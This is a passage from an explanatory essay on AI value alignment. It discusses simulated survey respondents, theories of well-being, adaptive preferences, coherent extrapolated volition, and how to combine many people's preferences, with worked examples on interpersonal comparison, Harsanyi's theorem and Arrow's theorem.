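|---|---|---|---|---|---|
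| Native | 5% | 20 | 1 | 1.00 | 83% |
| Fluent | 15% | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 12% |
| Basic | 30% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.06 | 5% |
| None | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

This avoids generating absurd people, such as a native English speaker who knows no English. But the program links two attributes only if a published source reports how they are related. If herders in one region distrust banks because of a collapse twenty years ago, and no source records this, the synthetic herders will trust banks as much as their neighbours do. Generating billions more wouldn't help, because they would all come from the same tables. For the million synthetic people they released, Li and colleagues matched world statistics only on age, region, gender and whether people live in a town or the country.

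### What the 91.5% measures

Li and colleagues tested whether simulated users behave according to the traits they are assigned. They chose ten traits, mostly matters of style such as politeness, humour and use of emoji, and gave each simulated user either a trait or its opposite. Another language model judged that the user had behaved accordingly in 366 of 400 trials (91.5%). This shows that a model told to play a rude person usually does so. The test involved no real people, so it can't show whether someone with the same record would behave the same way.

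The simulations sometimes failed even at acting. In the trials with desktop and phone apps, all five users who were supposed to be impolite stayed polite. With GPT-5.6 playing the users, the overall rate was about 12 points lower, and none of the users who were supposed to be long-winded rambled in any trial. Rude and long-winded people also have preferences, and a model that has learned to be courteous and concise may represent them poorly.

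The choice of model can matter more than the record. Li and colleagues showed the same simulated users a product page and asked which plan they would choose. With one model, 23.2% picked a paid plan; with another, 93.9% did. Li and colleagues describe such results as hypotheses to check with real people, and they don't want simulation to replace consulting the people a product affects.

### People who are offline

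ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people are offline, while 6.3 billion, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet. The share online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Women are less likely to be online than men, and rural people are less likely to be online than urban people.

People who are offline can still leave records. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, so phone records cover more people than browsing histories do. Census-takers and surveyors also visit villages in person. But many people who are online never write anything there, and many of those who do write use languages with few books or websites. A model may translate such a language tolerably well even if it was trained on very little text in which speakers argue about how to live.

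### How to answer like someone from Ghana

A language model has to answer from some point of view, even when it knows nothing about the person it is simulating. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues examined that default point of view using the World Values Survey. Political scientists summarise the survey's answers on a map with two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. When the researchers told a model to answer as a typical human being, its answers placed it among the Catholic countries of Europe.

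Telling a model to answer as an average person from a particular country brought its answers closer to those of real people there, but not close enough. Earlier studies had found the same. The simulated people were also far too alike. The model's Ghanaians were clustered together on the map, while real Ghanaians are spread over a large part of it.

Abels and colleagues estimated a country's answers to survey questions by describing its people's values to a model. They took real respondents from the country, turned each one's answers about matters such as religion, authority and family into a short description, and had the model answer other questions as that person. They then averaged the model's answers. Across twelve models and ten countries, from Iceland to Jordan, this usually worked better than giving the model a nationality or a list of demographic facts. It helped most in countries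 that the models knew least about, such as Ghana. The simulated answers still varied too little, so the researchers added a correction that spreads them out without changing the average.

This is good evidence that models can reason about values that rarely appear in their training text, once given a description of them. It also means surveyors have to question real Ghanaians first. They may not need many, since the estimates improved quickly with the first few descriptions and then levelled off. But for a people that no survey has reached, the estimates would return to the Catholic European default, partially adjusted for the people's name.

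### Borrowing from the neighbours

A statistician might object that nobody needs data on every group. Pollsters routinely estimate opinion in places where they have interviewed only a handful of people, using multilevel models, which combine a group's own answers with a prediction from related groups:

estimate = w × the group's own average + (1 − w) × the prediction from related groups

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

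Here *n* is the number of people asked in the group, σ measures how much people within a group differ, and τ measures how far groups typically are from the predictions for them. The more people the pollsters ask, the more weight the group's own answers get. Suppose the question is whether people support a new road, σ is 50 percentage points, and τ is 10.

| People asked in the group | Weight on their answers | Typical error using only their answers | Typical error of the combined estimate |
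|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No estimate | 10 points |
| 10 | 29% | 16 points | 8 points |
| 100 | 80% | 5 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 98% | 2 points | 2 points |

This is a strong reply. With ten answers, the combined estimate is twice as good as the answers alone, and even with none, an error of 10 points would be tolerable for many purposes. If offline villages differ from online ones mainly in age, income and religion, a model that accounts for how those things affect people's views can predict the offline villagers' views well.

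The 10 points in the first row, however, depend on the assumption that unobserved groups are no further from the pollsters' predictions than the observed ones, which are the only groups the pollsters can learn τ from. That is reasonable for a village that is offline because the cable hasn't got there yet, but not for a religious community that is offline because it rejects modern technology. A model would predict that community's views from those of similar people who are online, and would probably wrongly predict strong support for a phone mast.

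Combining also pulls estimates for unusual groups towards the norm. If eight out of ten people in a fishing village support the road and the prediction from related villages is 50%, the combined estimate is about 59%. That is the best guess on average over many villages, but a bad one for a village that really is different, perhaps because the road would get its fish to market.

A few answers are more useful than the table suggests, because they can expose a bad prediction. If the model predicts 50% support and all ten people asked are opposed, something is wrong with the prediction, since this would happen only about once in a thousand times if it were correct. Without any answers, an accurate estimate looks the same as a badly wrong one.

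### When there is nobody to ask

An AI's decisions affect babies, who can't say what they want and won't remember it as adults. On some moral views, animals' interests count too. An AI can still observe how babies and animals behave. A hen that can walk freely between two kinds of flooring shows which one it prefers, and the methods for inferring rewards from behaviour apply to the hen as they do to a taxi driver. A language model has only what adult humans have written about hens and babies, so it is better placed to predict what a farmer or a parent would say about them than what hens or babies want.

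An AI can't observe people who haven't been born yet. It could make some safe guesses about them from the living, for example that they will want to be healthy and to have friends. Their other preferences will depend partly on what the AI does in the meantime. If it predicts that they will want to live in enormous cities and builds nothing else, the people who grow up there may well want to live in enormous cities.

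## Is what people want, or would want on reflection, what is good for them?

Even an AI that knew everyone's preferences exactly would still have to work out what is good for them. People who grow up in very large cities, for example, may get exactly what they want and still be worse off than they would have been somewhere smaller.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers usually sort theories of well-being, or welfare, into three kinds.

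| What makes a life go well | What an AI could observe | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure, and the absence of pain | Laughter, tears, perhaps brain activity | A way to turn these signs into amounts of pleasure |
| Getting what one prefers | Choices, and whether the preferred thing happens | A rule for which preferences count |
| Having certain goods, such as health, education and friendship | Blood tests, school attendance, visits from friends | The list of goods, and how much each one matters |

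The three theories imply different advice for a mountaineer who badly wants to finish a miserable expedition. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, would tell her to turn back unless the pleasure of remembering the climb will make up for the suffering. Someone who thinks welfare is getting what one prefers would tell her to go on. Someone with an objective list of goods would have to weigh her achievement against the risk of losing toes to frostbite.

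Jeremy Bentham, one of the best-known hedonists, valued pleasures by how long they last and how intense they are. Suppose a good human life contains 100 units of pleasure a year for 80 years, while an oyster that can barely feel anything gets one unit a year. After 8,000 years, the oyster's total pleasure overtakes the human's. Some hedonists accept that the oyster's life would then be better, but many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. Pleasure is also hard to measure without asking people. Psychologists mostly measure happiness with self-reports or daily questionnaires, and an AI that inferred happiness from faces or brain scans would need such reports to calibrate its readings.

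Most alignment research relies on the second account. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes the dominant technical approach as treating preferences as an adequate representation of human values. Applying this account requires observing more than the person, even though it seems the easiest one for a machine that learns from choices. Fumagalli explains in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) that what matters is that the preferred thing happens, whether or not the person feels any satisfaction. On this account, a father who wants his estranged daughter to be happy is better off if she is, even if he never hears about it.

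With an objective list of what is good for people, an AI could learn a good deal about how infants and hermits are doing without asking them anything. But observation cannot show that friendship belongs on the list and fame doesn't. Gabriel thinks this is less of a problem than it sounds, because most people agree on the core of the list even if they disagree about the rest.

### Preferences as evidence

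People sometimes prefer what is worse for them because they have false beliefs, and sometimes they aren't trying to benefit themselves. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, conclude from this that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences.

In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished two motives for helping others, sympathy and commitment. Suppose a woman gives up a holiday to pay for a stranger's legal defence. If the thought of the stranger in prison would have made her wretched, she acts from sympathy, and paying is partly good for her. If she would have enjoyed the holiday and forgotten the case, but paid because she thought it was right, she acts from commitment. Her bank records would be the same either way, so an AI that took all her choices as evidence of her own welfare might conclude that paying legal bills is good for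 her and encourage her to pay more of them.

Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that preferences still matter to policy because they are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit people. They are good evidence when people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it. Otherwise, there is little reason to satisfy them. Both conditions usually hold when someone orders lunch, but they fail for the impulsive clicks that social media companies collect.

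This is a sensible position, and an AI could adopt it without choosing among the three accounts of welfare. But it makes exact knowledge of preferences much less useful. To find out when preferences are good evidence, the AI needs some other measure of welfare to compare them with, and a record of choices doesn't contain one.

### When people learn to want less

A person can be well informed, be trying to benefit herself, and still want too little because she has adjusted her desires to what she can get. Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences. The political theorist Jon Elster compared people who have them to the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with people who have been poor or oppressed for so long that they no longer hope for much.

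Suppose Lina lives in a village where women rarely do paid work. When an AI offers her a free training course, she turns it down 88% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the value of the course to her is ln(12/88), or about −2, compared with staying at home. The estimate is accurate, and Lina says she is content. Then a factory opens nearby and some of her friends take jobs there. A year later she would accept the course 88% of the time, so its value to her is now about +2.

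An AI that had served Lina's first preference would have stopped offering the course. Most people would call that a mistake and say the second figure is closer to what is good for her. But the AI can't simply trust the later preference. Someone who joins a firm where everyone works eighty hours a week may refuse to work weekends at first and insist on it after a year, and the figures for that change could be exactly the same as Lina's.

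Elster suggested distinguishing learning from adaptation by checking whether a preference lasts when circumstances change back. If the factory closes and Lina still wants the course, she has learned something about work. If the wish fades, her preferences were following whatever was available all along. An AI could observe this without asking her, but it would have to wait until the factory closed. If the wish fades, the test still doesn't show what is good for her.

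Sen and Nussbaum judge how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. On this view, Lina is better off if she could take a job, whether or not she does. An AI could observe much of this, such as whether employers hire women and what happens to the women who apply. Focusing on capabilities also protects Lina from an AI that would class her contentment as false and push her into the factory. But the judgement that having the option is good for her comes from Sen and Nussbaum, because Lina's first set of preferences didn't support it.

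### Can values be learned from facts?

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that every attempt to learn values purely from observation will run into this problem. Like Gabriel, they hold that no one can validly infer what anyone ought to do from premises that only describe the world. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned to talk from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist and misogynistic remarks.

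Selecting data to keep out people's biases requires designers to make ethical judgments of their own. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, discuss the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. If a culture values the members of a minority less, cars programmed to follow its answers would have the same bias. Designers can avoid this by leaving race out of the scenarios, but that is itself an ethical choice, and the result no longer describes the culture accurately.

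A defender of observation can reply that designers only have to supply one ethical premise, and the machine can learn the rest. Kim and his co-authors accept that a premise such as "machines ought to have our values 'no matter what'" makes the argument valid, but they ask which facts could justify it. Their earlier paper, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), also calls such a premise self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. For example, most people cheat a little, but few would want machines to.

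These are good objections to a machine that imitates people. They are much weaker against the premise "serve people's informed preferences", meaning what people would prefer if they had accurate information and thought carefully. If a machine that followed this premise saw people cheating on their taxes, it would infer that they like money or hate filling out forms, rather than start cheating itself.

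Facts can't justify this premise either, but that is true of every ethical principle, including the ones Kim and his co-authors prefer. One of theirs is that an act is ethical only if its reasons would still make sense if everyone who had them acted the same way. For example, a thief takes a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did this, the shop would install security and he couldn't get away with it, so the theft fails the test. A machine can learn from observation how shops respond to theft. So this approach also combines a premise with observed facts, and the disagreement is about which premises to use and how many.

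"Serve informed preferences" is hard to apply because it's unclear what counts as "informed". A smoker might want one thing after reading the statistics and another after spending a month on a cancer ward. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that economists who try to correct preferences, for example by ignoring choices made under addiction, have to bring in ideas from outside the preferences themselves. Information also doesn't guarantee decent or sensible aims. Gabriel notes that, on David Hume's view, a fully informed, perfectly rational person could still want to harm themselves or others.

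*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds two cases in which even perfect information doesn't help. In the first, someone has to choose between poverty in a democracy and a secure life without political freedom. They may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them, since a slightly better salary on one side wouldn't settle the choice. In the second, people deliberately change their values, as when someone practises an art in order to appreciate it better. The later self isn't necessarily better informed than the earlier one, so the premise doesn't determine which of them the machine should serve.

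A machine could learn from books and conversations how people use words such as "addiction" and "informed", and language models already use them well. This is a strength of the one-premise reply, and it is probably enough for most everyday decisions. Where people use the words differently, designers would have to either add premises or let an improved version of each person decide.

### What humanity would want if it knew more

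Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is based on what people would want on reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky calls this informed choice Fred's volition.

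CEV applies the same reasoning to the whole of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would start from a model of each person's mind, perhaps based on a complete readout of the brain, and work out what people would want under these conditions:

| Clause | What the AI would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | Correct people's false beliefs | Fred asks for box B |
| "Thought faster" | Give them more time and intelligence | Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana finds a simple one |
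| "Were more the people we wished we were" | Include the ways they would like to change | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to outgrow hatred, so the AI doesn't count the killing as his volition |
| "Had grown up farther together" | Model how people influence one another | Fred hears other people's arguments instead of thinking alone in a padded cell |
| "Where the extrapolation converges" | Leave options open when the result is unpredictable | Humanity hasn't yet made a decision on which its future depends |
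| "Where our wishes cohere" | Look for agreement, counting strength as well as numbers | A strong, clear wish of 10% of people could counter a weak, confused one of 60% |
| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Ask which desires people want it to consider | Fred may not want his grudges to count |
| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Let the result change or replace the procedure | Humanity might prefer something other than CEV |

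The last clause matters because Yudkowsky doesn't expect programmers to get the procedure right. He means CEV as a starting point that could be replaced by something better, chosen according to humanity's improved wishes.

Yudkowsky also wants the AI to be more cautious about acting on a volition the harder it would be to explain to the person who has it. If people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake. It might still stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. (By the end of the essay, Yudkowsky was no longer sure that rules like this belonged in the first version.)

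Paul Christiano proposed a more exact version in 2012. Researchers would collect detailed data about one person's brain and behaviour, and define the person mathematically as a simple model that fits the data. They would then define an imaginary environment in which this person has as much time to think as they want and a computer of unlimited power. The person could use the computer to consult simulations of other people. At the end, the person writes down a utility function, a rule that scores possible futures. The AI's goal is to maximise the function the person would write.

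The AI can reason about the result without running any of this, much as a mathematician can show that a number is even without working out all its digits. At first it might be confident only that the person wouldn't choose human extinction, which is already useful. The proposal leaves less than CEV does to the AI's interpretation of phrases such as "the people we wished we were", but it depends more on the one person whom the researchers choose.

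Neither proposal guarantees that the result is good for anyone. A wiser version of the woman who paid the stranger's legal bills might give away her house as well. Fumagalli describes a partial solution, which is to ask what the idealised person would want for the actual one. A chess champion might want a difficult tournament for herself but lessons for the beginner she used to be. The AI would have to specify that the idealised person is choosing for the actual person's own sake, or the choice could again reflect commitment rather than welfare. To specify that, it needs to know what counts as someone's own sake, which the three accounts of welfare define differently.

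### Can anyone compare lives they haven't lived?

The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single idealised self could judge between very different lives. Suppose a young woman could become a nun or a drummer in a touring band. To know what the convent is like for a believer, her idealised self would need to live there with a believer's faith and no memory of life on tour. If she lives the two lives one after the other, her memories of the first will alter her experience of the second. The AI could make her forget the first life before she begins the second, then give her both sets of memories at the end. But she would still have some particular temperament when she compared them, and she would reach a different verdict with the nun's temperament than with the drummer's.

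Connie Rosati added in 1995 that a person might not accept the judgement of her fully informed self. A young woman could reasonably ask why she should obey a version of herself who has lived two hundred lives and is now a stranger to her.

The best reply to such criticisms is to require only enough information for the choice at hand. Fumagalli defends theories that do this, while accepting that the criticisms cast doubt on theories that require complete information. Someone choosing between two flats needs to know about the rent and the neighbours, but doesn't need to have lived in both. I think most of what people want from an assistant is like this.

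The reply helps less with large choices, such as the one about the convent or the kind of society everyone will live in, and an AI acting for everyone would face many of them.

### Different lives, different values

The alignment writer Wei Dai raised a related problem. An AI might try to learn a person's values by placing simulated copies of that person in many situations, with false memories of how they got there. But people with different experiences end up with different values, so the AI would be studying many people instead of one.

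The natural reply is that the AI should act only on what the simulated copies of a person have in common. Suppose it simulates the same man reflecting 1,000 times. In 990 of the simulations he wants to keep his eyesight, and in 510 he wants to live in the country. The AI can protect his eyesight and let him choose where to live.

This works if the runs differ in ways that affect what the copies come to value. If all 1,000 copies think alone in a quiet room, they might all come to value solitude, and running a million more in the same conditions would only increase the AI's confidence in that result. The designers would have to vary where the copies think, who they talk to and what they read, and decide which variations are reasonable. They should presumably exclude a copy that changed its mind after torture, but might include one that changed its mind after a bereavement.

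### The order of reflection

Reflection can also lead a person to different conclusions depending on which belief he examines first. Suppose a man believes he should always be honest and always protect his family, and then learns that his brother has committed a crime. Given the same facts and arguments, he may decide that loyalty has limits if he examines honesty first and becomes convinced of it, or that honesty has limits if he starts with loyalty.

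Yudkowsky accepts that the order of the steps matters. The AI can't learn what wisdom is by consulting a wiser version of someone, because it would need to know what wisdom is to construct that version. It can start from what the person now means by wisdom, improve their knowledge, ask again, and repeat. The result may still depend on the first step, which programmers choose.

Yudkowsky would limit how many orders the AI's designers can try. They could try two or perhaps three to see whether one gives a coherent answer, but they shouldn't search through dozens of procedures for a result they like. This guards well against cheating, but it doesn't show that the chosen order is correct. If several reasonable orders give the same answer, it doesn't matter which one the designers choose. If the answers differ, the AI has learned that the question has no single answer for this person, and it could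 leave the decision alone.

### What if people never agree?

Two people who both reflect perfectly might still want incompatible things, but Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect more agreement than there is now. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes, which better information would correct. When people's wishes are combined, mutual hatreds also tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

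These are reasons for hope more than evidence. Yudkowsky admits that if only 20% of people turned out to care about kindness, the other 80% might approve a rule that let anyone with a computer create and torture innocent minds.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, recommends that an AI act only where people would agree. Nearly everyone would want an AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips. They might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should leave that choice to them. If the AI found no agreement on anything, even on not becoming paperclips, the designers should suspect a flaw in their method.

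That is a strong reply, because an AI that prevented only the disasters nearly everyone would want to prevent could do enormous good. But it gives up a large part of the original ambition. Yudkowsky suspects that people would want CEV to provide "emergency first aid" to civilisation and leave the rest to them. A system like that wouldn't have to know what is best for everyone. (How to weigh the wishes that still conflict is a separate problem.)

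### What could test a simulated reflection?

Predictions about short periods of reflection are easy to test. An AI could predict what a group of patients will think about an operation after they have read the evidence and thought about it for a week. Researchers could seal the predictions and compare them with what the patients decide. They could also change the order of the arguments for both the simulated and the real patients, and see whether their conclusions change in the same way.

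If an AI can predict how a person's views will change over a week, that is little evidence that it can predict how they would change over a thousand years of reflection. Suppose it predicts each week's change correctly 95% of the time, and any mistake makes all its later predictions wrong. The chance that it is still right after a year is 0.95⁵², or about 7%. Mistakes might matter much less if reflection tends to lead people back to the same conclusions, but a one-week test can't show whether it does.

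No one has reflected for a thousand years with perfect information, so researchers have nothing to compare simulations of such reflection with. Agreement among repeated runs shows only that the method is consistent. Researchers could show people the result and ask whether they accept it, but people might accept it because the AI is persuasive, or reject it because they haven't done the reflection that led to it. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Many would have been horrified by interracial marriage, but that would not have shown that anything had gone wrong.

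Yudkowsky nevertheless considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it and answer only yes or no. The judge could notice that the AI was about to do something monstrous, but couldn't confirm that it had found humanity's true volition. So even a plan that replaces humanity's answers with a simulation may include asking one real person to approve the result.

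### Could the simulations suffer?

A more detailed simulation of someone is likely to be more accurate, but it is also more likely to be a person itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI might create vast numbers of conscious simulations to study human psychology, then destroy them. To learn how a father would feel about losing his child, it might create a father who believes he has lost his. Simulating each of 8 billion people 1,000 times would create 8 trillion minds.

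Yudkowsky answers that the AI may not need so much detail. People can often predict what a friend would say without creating a second friend in their heads. An AI could also be unsure about every individual and still be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree on something. Christiano's proposal has a similar advantage, since the AI can reason about the deliberation without running it.

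Rough predictions are most likely to be enough for questions on which nearly everyone agrees. They are less likely to be enough for the young woman choosing between the convent and the band, because the answer depends on details of her character. Yudkowsky also worries that a ban on conscious simulations could bias the results or stop the process from starting. Which simulations are conscious is one of the moral questions the AI would use people's considered views to answer, but it would need at least a provisional answer before it could safely simulate anyone thinking about it.

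## How can many people's inferred preferences be combined?

Even if an AI knew what everyone would want on reflection, people would still want different things. Suppose a town can use an empty strip of land for a park or a road. Ana would gain 10 from the park, Ben would gain 6 from the road, and nobody else has a preference. An AI that adds up the gains would choose the park.

But the AI could double all of Ben's numbers and still predict every choice he makes. The road would then be worth 12 to him, and the AI would build it. Before the AI can add up what Ana and Ben want, it needs an interpersonal comparison, meaning a judgement that something matters more to one person than something else does to another.

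### What choices between gambles leave open

Gambles of the kind Amin and Singh describe don't determine the scale or zero point of a person's values. Suppose Ben is indifferent between a cycle path and a coin toss between the park and the road. If the park is worth 0 to him and the road 6, the path must be worth 3. If the road is worth 12, the path is worth 6. If the AI then adds 100 to each value, the park is worth 100, the road 112 and the path 106, which is still halfway between the other two.

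In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a general version of this. If someone's choices between gambles meet a few conditions of consistency, the person acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function *u*. The only other functions that do the same job have the form

a × u + c

where *a* is positive. Gambles therefore show how strong Ben's preferences are compared with one another, but they leave open his unit (*a*) and his zero point (*c*). The AI is in the position of someone reading two thermometers whose makers forgot to mark the units.

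The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show how one person's happiness compares with another's. He recalled a story about an official in India who told a high-caste Brahmin that governments should count everyone's happiness equally. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable standing nearby. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin and was willing to treat people as equals, but he didn't think he could prove the Brahmin wrong the way one scientist can prove another wrong.

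### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi showed that an AI in this position has good reason to add people's utilities up, even though the result depends on the units. Suppose that each person's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the preferences of whoever decides for everyone meet them too. Suppose also that the decider respects unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the decider, and if everyone prefers one of them, so does the decider. Then the decider must rank the options by a weighted sum,

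W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

with one weight for each person.

A decider who judges every outcome by how well the worst-off person does would break these conditions. Suppose a coin toss would give either Ana or Ben a prize worth 1 and leave the other with nothing, while the alternative would give each of them 0.4 for certain. Both prefer the coin toss, since it is worth 0.5 to each of them on average. However the coin lands, one of them ends up with 0, so the decider chooses the alternative against the wishes of both.

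The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If the AI doubles Ben's numbers and halves his weight, it still builds the park, but if it doubles them without changing his weight, it builds the road. Both choices satisfy Harsanyi's conditions.

Some economists also reject the conditions. Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that if Ana and Ben would benefit equally from a single dose of medicine, many of us would rather toss a coin than simply give it to Ana. With equal weights, the sum is the same either way, so Harsanyi's decider has no reason to prefer the coin toss.

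### Putting oneself in Ben's place

Harsanyi thought people make interpersonal comparisons all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. He also thought these comparisons can be right or wrong. If Ana and Ben react differently to a park, the difference must have causes, such as their bodies or upbringing, and those causes presumably work in much the same way in everyone.

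An AI could similarly learn a single function that takes a description of a person and a situation and returns a value, instead of learning a separate utility function for each person. It could also learn from comparisons people have already made. For example, courts award more for a lost leg than for a lost finger, and passengers give up their seats to people on crutches. Hardly anyone shares Robbins's doubts about comparisons like these.

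Nobody ever gets to choose between being Ana with a park and being Ben with a road, so the AI could multiply the function's values for Ben by any positive number without contradicting any choice that either of them has made. To rule this out, it has to assume that people who are alike in body and behaviour have feelings of about the same strength, or that people's judgements of how strongly different people feel are roughly right. Both assumptions are reasonable, and designers could build them in, as they could the premise about people's mistakes. But the assumptions help least with people who are unlike most others, and the judgements the AI learns from may include the Brahmin's.

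### When consistency looks like caring

Many systems make an interpersonal comparison without their designers noticing. Choices alone don't reveal the rationality parameter β, so most researchers set it to the same number for everyone. This does little harm when a machine studies one person, but when it adds up many people's preferences, the assumption affects how much weight each person's preferences get.

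Suppose Ana and Ben care equally about getting their way. Ana picks her preferred option 90% of the time. Ben, who works nights, picks his preferred option only 60% of the time.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True strength of preference | 1 | 1 |
| Picks the preferred option | 90% | 60% |
| Strength the machine infers with β = 1 | ln(90/10) = 2.20 | ln(60/40) = 0.41 |

Ana now counts more than five times as much as Ben, only because her choices are more consistent. It would take six people like Ben to outweigh her. People who are using a website in their second language, or whose hands shake when they tap a screen, might count for less in the same way. Watching Ben for longer would make the estimate of 0.41 more precise but would not bring it closer to 2.20.

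The machine could offer Ana and Ben $5 each and estimate each person's β from how often they take it. But this works only if $5 is worth the same to both of them, which is another interpersonal comparison.

Response times are a more promising source of information, because people tend to decide quickly when they care a lot. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence for two options, with random jitter, until the balance reaches a threshold. The probability of choosing the better option is

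1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

where *v* is the strength of the preference and *b* is the threshold, which says how much evidence the person waits for. Choices alone reveal only *b* × *v*. If everyone has the same threshold, though, the times reveal it, and a machine can then work out the population's average strength of preference from one timed choice per anonymous person.

Echenique and colleagues tried this on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared the estimated preferences with the average of separate estimates for each person, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. Estimates from timed choices scored about 0.998, while those from choices alone levelled off at about 0.994. Timing did improve the estimates, but only slightly, because choices alone already gave a nearly perfect match on this task.

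However, Ana and Ben have different thresholds. When thresholds vary, the method's estimate tends towards the lowest one in the population. The researchers suggest estimating thresholds separately for groups that are likely to differ, such as users of different interfaces. Even with the correct threshold for every individual, the method would still rely on the assumption that everyone has the same amount of jitter, which the model sets to 1. If Ana's preferences, jitter and threshold were all twice as large, she would make the same choices at the same speed.

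### Choosing a common scale

Since observation doesn't supply a common scale, designers might pick one, and money is the obvious candidate. The commuter who faced a toll revealed what ten minutes were worth to her in dollars, whatever her β was, and a machine could convert everyone's preferences into dollars the same way. But if Ana is rich, she may offer $1,000 for the park without caring much about it, while Ben can't afford $100 for a road he needs to get to work. Governments can correct for this by giving extra weight to poor people's dollars, but they have to decide how much.

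Another possibility is to rescale each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Ana and Ben then tie, which seems fair if the aim is to give them an equal say, but less fair if Ana would mildly enjoy the park and Ben would lose his job without the road.

The rescaled numbers also depend on which options are being considered. Suppose somebody proposes a rubbish dump. Ana minds it no more than the road, but Ben prefers the park to the dump as strongly as he prefers the road to the park.

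| | Park | Road | Dump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The dump is now at the bottom of Ben's scale, which halves his preference for the road over the park, so the park wins. A park supporter could cause this by proposing a dump that nobody wants.

Multiplying people's gains avoids the problem of units. If the AI doubles Ben's numbers, it doubles the product for every option, so the ranking stays the same. Suppose the town leaves the choice to chance, with probability *p* of a park. Ana's expected gain is 10*p* and Ben's is 6(1 − *p*), and the product is largest when *p* is one half. It would also be largest at one half if Ben's 6 were 12 or 600. But the AI has to measure the gains from some starting point, usually what would happen without an agreement. That can build an existing injustice into the result, because someone who starts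 with nothing will often settle for very little.

A decider could also protect whoever is worst off. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, give the example of one policy that is worth 3 to one person and 0 to another, and a second that is worth 1 to each. The first has the higher total, but a decider protecting the worst off would choose the second. This rule can require huge sacrifices from everyone else for a tiny improvement to one life. The AI also has to know who is worst off, which depends on where it sets the zero point on each person's scale. With the original numbers, one person gets 0 whatever the town builds. Adding 5 to all of Ana's numbers or all of Ben's wouldn't change what either of them does, but it would determine which option the rule favours. If the AI adds 5 to Ben's, the worst-off person gets 5 with the park and 0 with the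 road, so the rule favours the park. If it adds 5 to Ana's instead, the rule favours the road.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting can fail to pick a winner, even though it seems to avoid these difficulties by needing only each person's ranking. Suppose a third resident, Cara, joins in, and the town is also considering a clinic. Ana ranks the park first, then the road, then the clinic. Ben ranks the road first, then the clinic, then the park. Cara ranks the clinic first, then the park, then the road. Two out of three prefer the park to the road, two out of three prefer the road to the clinic, and two out of three prefer the clinic to the park, so each option loses to another by majority vote.

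In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other rule based on rankings escapes trouble either. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. A rule takes everyone's rankings and produces a collective ranking. Arrow's theorem is that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent collective ranking, whatever rankings the voters have.
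- If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, the collective ranking puts *x* above *y*.
- The collective ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how each voter ranks *x* against *y*, not on what they think of other options.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose preference between any two options always becomes the collective one.

An AI could not get around this just by finding out how strongly each person prefers one option to another. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) sets out which rules for combining preferences meet conditions similar to Arrow's and also treat everyone alike.

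| What the AI can compare between people | Possible ways to rank the options |
|---|---|
| Nothing, even if it knows the strength of each person's preferences on that person's own scale | None |
| Gains and losses | The sum |
| Who is better off than whom | How the worst-off person does, or how the best-off person does |
| Both of these | Any of the above |
| Both, on a scale with a true zero | Any of the above, the product, or a sum of powers |

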